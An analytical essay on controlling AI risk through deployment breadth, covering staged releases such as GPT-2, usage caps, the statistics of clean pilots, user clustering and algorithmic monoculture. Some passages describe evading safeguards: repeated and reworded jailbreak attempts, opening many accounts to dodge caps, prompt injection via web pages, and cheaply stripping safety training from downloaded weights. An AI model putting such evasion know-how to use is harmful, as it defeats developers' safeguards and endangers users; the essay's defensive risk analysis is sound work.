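# How widely an AI model is deployed, as a control on risk separate from its capability

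## What deployment breadth is and how developers set it

The deployment breadth of an AI model is how many people or organisations can use it, who they are, and how much they may use it. Capability is what the model can do for a user with full access, regardless of how many such users there are. A developer can change how much harm a model does without changing the model itself, because harm occurs only when someone uses the model and something goes wrong. Developers have controlled deployment breadth since at least 2019, usually under the name of "staged" or "phased" release, and in 2026 several of them restricted their most capable models to vetted users.

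Suppose a company finishes a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text, and offers it to 20 firms. Each firm has 50 employees who send 20 requests a day, so the model answers 20,000 requests a day. Six weeks later the company opens the same model to everyone, and ten million people send ten requests a day each, for a total of 100 million. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, and it can be counted in requests, conversations or users. Counted in requests, exposure has grown 5,000-fold, while the model's capability has stayed the same.

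Opening access to the public changes more than the number of users. The 20 firms signed contracts and mostly asked about their work, while the public includes children, people in distress and fraudsters. When ten million people rely on one system, their combined use can also have effects that no single firm's use could produce, such as a whole generation of students handing in essays with the same argument. Widening access can therefore mean more use of the same kind, use by different people, and effects that exist only because many people use one system. All three usually happen together, and evidence about one is little help in understanding the others.

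Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the debate over "open" and "closed" models conflates two decisions, how capable a system may become and who may obtain that capability. Breadth also depends on how easily people can use a model once it is available, and Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction between availability and accessibility in *Beyond Release*. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but they estimated that the graphics processors needed to run it at its original precision cost at least $300,000. An easy chat interface brings in people who could never have operated the model without it, including some with bad intentions.

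### The controls

The bluntest control is a cap on the number of users, through a waiting list or a fixed number of invitations. It reduces exposure but does little else if later users resemble earlier ones. It also doesn't limit how much each person uses the model. Stability AI reported in its 2022 *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that just over 10,000 testers of its image generator were making 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each. Users are harder to count when customers build their own products on a model, since one customer may bring a million users. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore lists a cap on end users and a cap on applications as separate tools.

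A developer that runs the model on its own computers can stop admitting users at any time. It can also remove existing users, though this becomes more disruptive as they come to depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. They doubt that companies would withdraw a model as quickly if many businesses relied on it.

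Choosing trusted testers changes who uses the model and usually how many people do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the earliest users are often the developer's own staff. Google followed this order in 2022 with AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its language model LaMDA 2. Thousands of employees tested the model first, and Quartz reported in May that Google would next invite selected academics, researchers and policymakers. Deborah Raji, a researcher who audits AI models, objected that outsiders could get only a skewed picture of the system while the company decided which prompts to allow. Her complaint was about accountability, but it also applies to what Google could learn, because invited academics typing permitted prompts are a poor sample of the public.

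A contract can restrict such testers closely. When the developer OpenAI shared its language model GPT-2 with outside researchers in 2019, its standard agreement limited them to approved uses and barred them from passing the model on. They had to report on their work every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Either side could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice. Where testers only send requests to a hosted model, the developer can cut off their access. Testers can still give others access by sharing a screen or a password, or by passing on the file if they hold the model itself.

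A third control is the staged opening of an application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers and receives the answers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual course. The developer first admits a few selected companies, whose copies of the service it can update or withdraw with little disruption, and then admits a wider group. It can also open the functions one at a time. OpenAI's original API for GPT-3 accepted only queries, but a developer may later add fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. Fine-tuning changes what customers can make the model do, so a staged opening sometimes changes more than who has access.

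An API also changes how a model is used, because software can send requests around the clock and its users may be customers of the developer's customers, people the developer never sees. Closing the API later is technically easy, but it breaks every product that depends on it.

Usage caps limit how much one account can do, for example by restricting messages per day or turns per conversation. One common mechanism is the "token bucket", in which each account has an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. Each request uses some of the allowance, and a user who runs out has to wait. A cap lowers exposure without denying anyone access, and it is the easiest of these controls to reverse because the developer can raise or lower it by changing one setting. However, caps apply to each account separately, so a determined person can get around them by opening several accounts.

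Some caps also change what a model can do for its users. O'Brien and colleagues classify forced conversation restarts as capability restrictions, because the model can no longer use the earlier exchange. Microsoft imposed this kind of cap in 2023 when it limited the number of turns in Bing chatbot conversations.

Finally, a developer can admit or exclude users by country or type of customer, by blocking internet addresses, requiring proof of identity, or keeping a list of approved organisations. It can also forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure could cause serious injury. These limits change the mix of languages, laws and purposes involved in the model's use. The developer can lift them at once and reimpose them almost as fast, though people can evade an address check by disguising their location. The limits also disadvantage the people they exclude. *The Gradient of Generative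 AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of a region at war, where cutting off access may prevent disinformation but also takes the tool away from everyone else there.

By 2025 developers had written such controls into their published safety policies, though often loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise of "phased release, trusted users, and usage studies" for models with novel or advanced capabilities. A promise of phased release does not by itself specify what a developer must establish in one phase before starting the next. The assessment gave the company 25% for how precisely it defined its deployment measures, because the policy did not tie them to any particular danger or level of danger.

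### Tightening after release

Developers can also use these controls to narrow access when something goes wrong. *Deployment Corrections* is a plan for doing so, modelled on how computer security teams respond to incidents. It sorts the measures into five types: restrictions on users, limits on frequency, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown.

Developers set breadth mainly through user limits and frequency limits. A blocklist removes particular people or groups. An allowlist gives chosen users wider access, and in an emergency it lets the developer shut out everyone else while a hospital or power company keeps its service. Frequency limits are hard caps on the prompts people may submit in a given time, on the calls the model may make to other software, and on the total numbers of end users and applications. The developer can set these caps by hand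 or have them trigger automatically, which matters when a failure could spread before people can meet to decide on a response.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. After a long period of safe commercial use, a company yields to customer demand and sharply raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Some customers have been experimenting with software that feeds a model's answers back to it as new instructions, so that it can work through a task unattended. Under the old cap, these programs stalled several minutes into each hour. The higher cap lets them keep running, start-ups package them for ordinary customers, and their use grows rapidly. Journalists then discover that a political group has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that other agents are searching for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores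 the cap for all but approved safety-critical customers, spends several months identifying the culprits, and then lifts it again.

The case is fictional and doesn't show how often this happens, but any real pilot faces the same difficulty. The company had a long record of safe use, but it had gathered that record under the cap. The model's weights didn't change when the cap did, but the cap had prevented a whole kind of use, so the record held no information about that use.

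### GPT-2 and the scale of release options

In the best-known staged release of a language model, OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 one at a time, from smallest to largest. It announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the three larger versions, for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. It published the version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, that February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

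OpenAI treated the size of its GPT-2 models as a proxy for their capability. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that larger models tended to write more reliably coherent text, and that OpenAI meant to use findings from the smaller models when deciding whether to release the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI was more inclined to release the largest version because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one.

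So each stage gave the public a stronger model. Access to the largest version did widen, from OpenAI's staff to four research partners and then to everyone, but no stage released the same model to gradually more of the general public. Anyone who concluded from an uneventful summer with one size that the next was safe had to assume that a more capable model would behave like a less capable one, and that people who had not yet misused the model would continue not to. In August 2019, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan for the largest.

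By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. It had watched public forums, where it saw talk of spam and phishing but no working code, and it admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Withholding the model had also become less useful, since more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated it.

"Staged release" has thus covered two practices, and Solaiman's paper of 2023 helps to separate them. Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arranged the options on a scale of six levels:

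1. fully closed, with no access outside the developer;
2. gradual or staged release, with GPT-2 as the example;
3. hosted access, usually through a web page;
4. access through the cloud or an API;
5. downloadable;
6. fully open, with the training data and other components as well.

Staging by users belongs with a further choice that Solaiman describes, whether to restrict a system to selected people or open it to the public. It does not fit neatly on the second level because a developer can make that choice at the hosted, API and downloadable levels. The company with 20 client firms stays on the API level throughout and removes the restriction on who can use the system.

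### Where control ends

A developer can withdraw a model from an API but cannot recall one it has released for download. Anyone who has the file of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the model on a suitable computer without permission. According to Toh and Jain, the developer can no longer monitor how a downloaded copy is used, limit its rate of use, spot anomalies, revoke access, update its safeguards, investigate abuse or retire it. The holder can also remove the safety training, which researchers did to a large version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. *Deployment Corrections* excludes openly published models from its plan because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them.

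Stable Diffusion showed in 2022 that restricting access to a model's weights may limit its spread only briefly. Stability AI planned a staged release in which it would host the model for beta testers and give the weights to approved researchers before releasing them publicly. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which rests on a single news report, dates the incident to 17 August and places the leak on the message board 4chan, where users reportedly made pornographic fakes of celebrities. The public release came on 22 August, as Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, so on that dating the company lost control of the weights five days before it released them.

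The stages of this release differed almost only in who had access. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the public version as only slightly further trained than the one researchers already had. But a pilot that hands out weights stays small only as long as every participant keeps the file private. Gipiškis and colleagues add that the risk of a leak can grow with each person admitted, while tracing its source becomes harder. Researchers have looked for compromises, such as splitting a model between the user's device and a server or locking it to particular hardware. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether hardware locking could work for staged releases at all.

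A developer that keeps its model's weights private can adjust access more freely. It can start with 20 firms, watch what happens, and then widen or reduce access. But widening access means inferring from a few users what will happen with many. The developer has to judge whether six weeks of requests without an incident from the firms in the example show that wide release is safe.

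## The arithmetic of rare failures and growing use

Assume first that the failure rate p, the share of requests in which a specified harm occurs, stays constant as more people use the model. The expected number of failures in n requests is then n × p. In the example, the 20 firms sent 840,000 requests in six weeks, counting weekends. If the model fails once in a million requests, the developer should expect 0.84 failures over those six weeks. After the public launch, with 100 million requests a day, the developer should expect 100 failures a day.

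The firms may still see no failures. Each request has a probability of 1 − p of passing safely. If the requests are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another, all n pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 57% for the six weeks. The developer has a 43% chance of seeing no failures from a model that will fail 100 times a day after launch.

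*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to convert test results into expected failures in deployment. It presents the result as a first-order approximation, because real failures can be correlated and real users can adapt or attack. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper compares three definitions, the narrowest of which counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and any answer the model should have refused to give.

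### What a clean pilot rules out

In practice the developer doesn't know p. After a pilot (a limited release used to judge whether to widen access) with no failures, dividing failures by requests gives an estimate of zero, which is probably too optimistic. It is more useful to ask how high the rate could be before a clean pilot became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5%, so we set

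(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

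Suppose 1,000 testers make 100 requests each and nothing goes wrong. That pilot has 100,000 requests, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion requests would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the pilot can't show that. If the model failed on average once in 100,000 requests, it would produce 10,000 failures in a billion, and 37% of pilots this size would still have no failures.

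Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to the sets of prompts that laboratories use to test models for harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers on one widely used set of 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur also calculated that for an unsafe model to have less than a 5% chance of passing cleanly, a test needs 299 prompts if the harm occurs once in 100 answers, and about 300,000 if it occurs once in 100,000. Kaur concludes that such tests are informative about common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones, which seems right for pilots too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying point to work on software reliability from 1993.

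A test with no failures is particularly weak evidence that a new safeguard has worked. If a model failed once in 1,000 requests before the safeguard, a developer might think it equally likely that the rate is unchanged or that it has halved to once in 2,000. By Kaur's formula, a run of 520 prompts with no failures lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. Exactly one failure in the same run would raise it to about 61%. When harms are this rare, a single failure is stronger evidence than a run with none, although the opposite is true for common harms.

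The rule of three also assumes that the developer chose n in advance. But developers tend to watch the results, fix what goes wrong and stop when the record looks good. Suppose the true rate is 3 in 100,000 and none of the fixes work. Each run of 100,000 requests then has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and a developer that starts again after every bad run has a 64% chance of getting a clean one within 20 attempts. If it reports only the last run, it will claim a bound that its testing doesn't support.

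Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. It applies to a narrower quantity, the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. They focus on unseen kinds because, they reason, developers can repair known ones or plan for them. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testing continues, if the test requests resemble those in deployment or the developer can correct for a known difference.

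### Counting requests or counting users

So far the calculation has treated the 100,000 requests as independent trials, which is reasonable if failures occur at random. But some failures depend mainly on who is using the model. A model may give poor advice to anyone who writes in a particular language, or go along with the delusions of anyone who is psychotic. If a tester isn't such a person, their hundredth request reveals almost nothing more about these failures than their first.

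In the extreme case, where failures depend entirely on the user, the pilot contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.3% of users. If a billion requests come from ten million people making 100 each, up to 30,000 people could be affected. If all their requests failed, there would be up to three million failures, a hundred times the earlier figure.

Most failures probably lie between these extremes. Statisticians handle such cases with a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of requests per user and ρ measures how strongly one user's results resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The effective sample size is the number of requests divided by the design effect. With 100 requests per tester and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 100,000 requests are equivalent to about 9,200 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation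 and recommends modelling the dependence directly when calculating a bound.

Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published about its model Claude 2. Anthropic ran 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported four cases in which the model's response was worse than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer because Anthropic counted how many prompts went wrong, not how many of the 1,640 answers did.

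### How far to widen at once

Suppose a stage of n requests passes cleanly and the next stage is r times as large. The bound on the failure rate is 3/n and the next stage contains r × n requests, so the expected number of failures in it can be as high as

(3/n) × (r × n) = 3r.

The n cancels, so the bound on the number of failures depends only on the factor by which use grows. After a stage with no failures, a tenfold increase allows up to about 30, whether use grows from 10,000 requests to 100,000 or from ten million to 100 million. A larger pilot lowers the bound on the failure rate, but if the developer uses its success to justify growing by the same factor, the bound on the number of failures stays the same. In the example of the 20 firms, use grew 5,000-fold, so six weeks without a failure allow up to about 15,000 failures in the next six.

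This is the main argument for widening deployment in steps. Suppose a developer has seen no failures in 100,000 requests and wants to expand to 100 million, and the model fails at the bounding rate of 3 in 100,000. Expanding all at once would produce about 3,000 failures. If the developer instead increased use tenfold at each step, the first step, to 1 million requests, would produce about 30, and the developer could stop there. The benefit depends on the developer noticing the failures in time and on the first 30 being tolerable, so it is small if a single failure would be a disaster.

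Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, reached a similar result with a different method. With self-driving vehicles in mind, they estimated the probability that no mishap would occur in the next period of use. They start from the assessor's prior confidence that the system is free of dangerous design faults and so will never cause a mishap of this kind. They make no assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, and use whichever rate gives the most pessimistic forecast. That rate is low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of getting through the first period without a mishap, but high enough to make one likely in the next. The resulting probability depends only on the prior confidence and the ratio of future to past use.

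| Next stage as a multiple of the clean stage | Expected failures the clean stage still allows | Prior confidence in a fault-free system needed for 95% confidence in a clean next stage (Bishop and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 15 | 92% |
| 10 | 30 | 93% |
| 100 | 300 | 95% |

By the last row, the clean stage adds almost nothing. Anyone who is 95% confident that a stage a hundred times larger will also be clean must have been about that confident before the pilot began. Few developers could honestly claim even 82% confidence that a chatbot will never fail in some specified way, and Bishop and colleagues don't expect such confidence for consumer cars on public roads either. For those cars, they instead use confidence that the failure rate is below some small number, which works as an approximation during early, limited use.

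They also convert the ratio into calendar time. In their example, a test fleet of five vehicles runs for two years without a mishap, and the assessor's prior confidence is 92%. If the fleet stayed at five, that record would support 95% confidence for another ten years. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the record supports that confidence for only the next ten months, because the larger fleet drives the permitted distance sooner. If the factory adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period is 15.4 months.

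Use of a public AI product can grow in this way without anyone deciding to widen access. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million a year later. At a constant failure rate per message, the number of failures would have grown 5.8-fold. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so a developer that calculates r from the number of users alone will underestimate it.

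### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record only means that the developer noticed no failures. If it notices a share d of them, then noticed failures occur at a rate of p × d. The rule of three applies to that rate, so p × d is at most about 3/n, and the bound on the true rate becomes

p ≤ 3/(n × d).

If the developer runs 100,000 requests and notices one in ten failures, the bound rises from 3 to 30 in 100,000, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion requests. In effect, the developer has run a pilot a tenth of the size. The same correction changes the limit for the next stage from 3r to 3r/d.

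*Missing data as data* uses burglary to illustrate the problem. If 99% of a city's people report that they have not been burgled, burglary there is at least rare. If only 10% report and none of them has been burgled, burglary may still be common among the other 90%.

Drug safety has a rough convention for unreported cases. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten. Multiplying a count of zero changes nothing, so in that case the correction has to go into the bound.

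A pilot doesn't reveal d, which also varies with the kind of failure. Testers will quickly report obvious nonsense but may not recognise a plausible falsehood, and someone who wanted help with a fraud has no reason to complain about receiving it. Kaur recommends a "positive control" for laboratory tests, in which evaluators try their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and see how often they detect it. A developer could do something similar in a pilot by planting known failures among the records that its reviewers check.

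### Signs of mental illness among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied the first share by the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT then had and got 560,000 people. The same calculation for the second share gives 1.2 million. By late September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If the shares have stayed the same, the numbers are now 840,000 and 1.8 million. That assumption is quite uncertain,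 since OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users changed.

A pilot could easily miss these people. If 1,000 testers resembled ChatGPT's users exactly, there would be a 50% chance that none of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a 22% chance that none showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. Real testers are often a company's own staff or invited professionals, and a pilot with them may well be more likely to miss such people.

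Both percentages describe users, not failures of the model. Harm requires a user in this state and a bad response from ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that its latest update had cut undesired responses in these conversations by about 65%, but it gave no absolute rate for ordinary use. Its new model behaved as desired in 92% of a set of test conversations about mental health, though OpenAI had chosen hard cases and said that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that the model responds badly to 1% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania. That is 7 users in a million each week, or 5,600 people among 800 million. A developer would need to observe about 430,000 users for a week without a failure before the rule of three could exclude a rate that high.

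OpenAI's figures also show how strongly such conversations cluster by user. It estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Chatterji and colleagues reported 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. If the messages with these signs were spread independently across users, about 0.26% of users would send at least one in a week. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07%, so the messages must come from fewer people, who send three or four each on average. Rounding can't explain the gap, because independence would predict 0.13% of users even if the true share of messages were 0.005%. A developer that treated each message as a separate trial would therefore overestimate how much its pilot had shown about these users.

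Checking whether a new version makes matters worse takes a larger trial still. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a random share of users and leaves the rest on the old one. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania under the old version and the new one doubles this to 0.14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs

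n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The answer is about 33,600. Each group has to be that large because even then the developer would expect only about 24 such users in one and 47 in the other.

This assumes that the developer can identify these users without error. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and that even an accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million users, a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would catch 630 of the 700 real cases and flag almost 10,000 other people. If the number of real cases doubled, the flagged share would rise only from 1.06% to 1.12%, and each group in the A/B test would need about 440,000 users to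 detect the increase.

### What a usage cap does to repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability, e, is the chance that a model produces a specified harmful output when it answers a fixed request once. A user who sends that request m times gets the harmful output at least once with probability 1 − (1 − e)^m. This is the formula from the start of this section, applied to one person's attempts instead of everyone's requests. Laboratories also use the elicitation probability to forecast failures before a launch.

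If e is 1 in 1,000, a user who sends 5,000 requests in a day has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A cap of 50 a day reduces that to 5%. ChatGPT's average user sends about four messages a day, so the cap hardly affects ordinary use, but it also does little to reduce accidental failures among such users.

The cap delays a patient attacker more than it stops one. Someone who uses the full allowance for 30 days makes 1,500 attempts and has a 78% chance of success. An attacker in a hurry can open more accounts. With k accounts, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − e)^(m × k), so 20 accounts with 50 requests each give a 63% chance in a single day. If the developer can't tell that one person owns all 20 accounts, the effective cap is 1,000 requests a day. With a cap of 25, the attacker would need 40 accounts for the same chance, so the protection comes mostly from whatever makes new accounts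 hard to open, such as a payment or an identity check.

The formula also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers sent models the same prompts many times. The overall failure rate was about 5.5%, even at the setting that makes answers least random. If every prompt had that chance of causing a failure each time, an attacker who sent one prompt 20 times would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead 5.5% of prompts always caused a failure and the rest never did, the overall rate would be the same, but repeating a prompt would not help the attacker, who would do better to try different ones.

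Skilled attackers reword a request after each refusal, based on the model's reply. Their chance of success can therefore rise from one attempt to the next, and a cap calculated from a fixed e will then be too high. This dependence between attempts also matters when a developer counts its evidence. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 probes, each building on the last, has carried out one trial. If ten such experts fail to break a model during a pilot, the developer has ten trials, however many requests they sent. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 30%, and solving the equation exactly gives 26%.

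## Why wider release can change the kind of harm as well as the amount

Multiplying a pilot's failure rate by a larger number of requests assumes that the rate stays constant. But a failure rate is an average over the people who use the model. If group i sends a share wᵢ of the requests, and the model fails on a share pᵢ of that group's requests, the overall rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

So p changes when the mix of users changes, even if the model works exactly as well as before for every group.

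In the example of the 20 firms, the model failed once in a million requests. Suppose that 2% of requests after the public launch come from children, whom the firms didn't employ, and that the model fails on one in 10,000 of their requests. The overall rate is then about 3 in a million. With 100 million requests a day, the developer should expect about 300 failures a day instead of 100, and about two-thirds of them will affect children.

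A developer that knows who its public users will be can reweight the pilot's results, but only for groups that took part. If children had sent 100 of a pilot's 100,000 requests, all without a failure, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above 3% for them. If they had sent none, the pilot would provide no evidence about them, however long it ran.

### New users

The same answer can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put questions about health and money to three leading models, then used another model to rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when the rater had no information about the user. When it also had a profile of a highly vulnerable person, who might be poor, ill and isolated, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). They scored 5 or 6 for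 people with few vulnerabilities.

Real users might mention their circumstances, so the researchers also added up to five facts about the person to each question. This didn't fully close the gap. Kempermann and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they didn't formally check the ratings against human experts' ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the ratings dropped for all three models and in both subjects. A pilot among healthy, well-paid professionals would probably make a model's advice look safer than it is for the public.

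It's harder to predict how a new language will affect the rate. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five families with harmful requests in ten languages, counting the same model at different settings separately. Twenty-two of the configurations failed most in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok, which together gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier research that found models were least safe in languages with little text to train on.

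*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated one of the earlier tests with 13 recent models. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between languages with little training text and languages with plenty was within 1%. So a developer can't assume that a pilot in English makes a model look either safer or less safe than it is. But both tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses equally well in every language could still give poor help to a Swahili speaker in distress.

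### Attackers who wait

Public access also lets in attackers whom the developer would not have chosen as users. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available, including to malicious users. They do not measure how often this happens.

An attacker who already has access during the pilot may also have reasons to wait until the launch. The developer knows who its testers are, and exploiting a flaw gives the developer a chance to fix it. If the victims are other users, as when an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the model to read, there will be many more of them after the launch. But waiting is risky, because the developer may fix the flaw anyway or someone else may use it first. An attacker who wants quick money might not wait.

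A pilot without an attack is therefore stronger evidence of safety if attackers would probably have struck during it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that one of its testers has found a serious flaw and means to exploit it. If such a tester would have a 90% chance of striking during the pilot, a pilot without an attack lowers the developer's estimate from 50% to 9%. If the chance of striking is only 10%, the estimate falls only to 47%. Running the pilot for longer won't help much if the tester is waiting for the restrictions to end.

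### Errors that many institutions share

Some harms arise only when many people or institutions use the same system. Suppose a million qualified people all apply to the same five employers, and each employer uses a program that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the programs make independent errors, all five employers will reject about 10 of these people, but if the employers run the same model and it rejects the same people each time, all five will reject 100,000.

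| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections by each employer | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People whom all five wrongly reject | 10 | 100,000 |

A pilot at any one employer would find an error rate of 10% whether the five employers share a model or use separate ones. The total number of errors is also the same, so the constant-rate formulas give the same result in both cases. But with a shared model, 100,000 qualified people can't get a job at any of the five.

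*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome "systemic failure". It measures how far decisions coincide by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the example, this ratio is 10,000. The paper also tests whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, while the effects of sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) were mixed and depended on how it was adapted.

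Shared errors can also happen at the same time. If 100 banks have separate fraud filters and each filter fails on 1% of days, an average of one bank is unprotected each day. If they all rely on one filter that fails equally often, all 100 are unprotected on one day in a hundred. The average is still one bank a day, but criminals could target all 100 at once.

Sharing a system can do damage even if it is more accurate than what it replaced. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

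If two competing firms use the same hiring algorithm, whichever hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use recruiters instead, the recruiters will sometimes prefer different people, and then the second firm gets its own recruiter's first choice. Under fairly mild conditions, that person is better on average than a second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to adopt whatever its rival does. Yet if both adopt it, both end up worse off than if they had kept their recruiters. This algorithm can't be too much better than the recruiters, because a nearly perfect one would improve the firms' combined results even if both used it.

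A pilot at one firm would correctly show that this algorithm chooses better candidates than the firm's recruiter, but it would not reveal the loss that appears when the second firm adopts the algorithm too. That loss may not matter much in some markets. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a different model of hiring and concludes that monoculture, many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. The paper does not establish how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

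*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real hiring. It uses records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company pymetrics assessed all of them, using models (not language models) that scored how they played online games. On average the models recommended against 41.8% of applications. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been recommended for none of them, but the actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions it was 4%, also more than chance would produce.

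For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which probably had few screening vendors in common. The pattern of rejections was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed the applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and even recruiters who never consult each other tend to agree about the weakest. Some of the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore come from differences between the applicants rather than from the shared vendor. The records also can't show how many rejections were mistakes.

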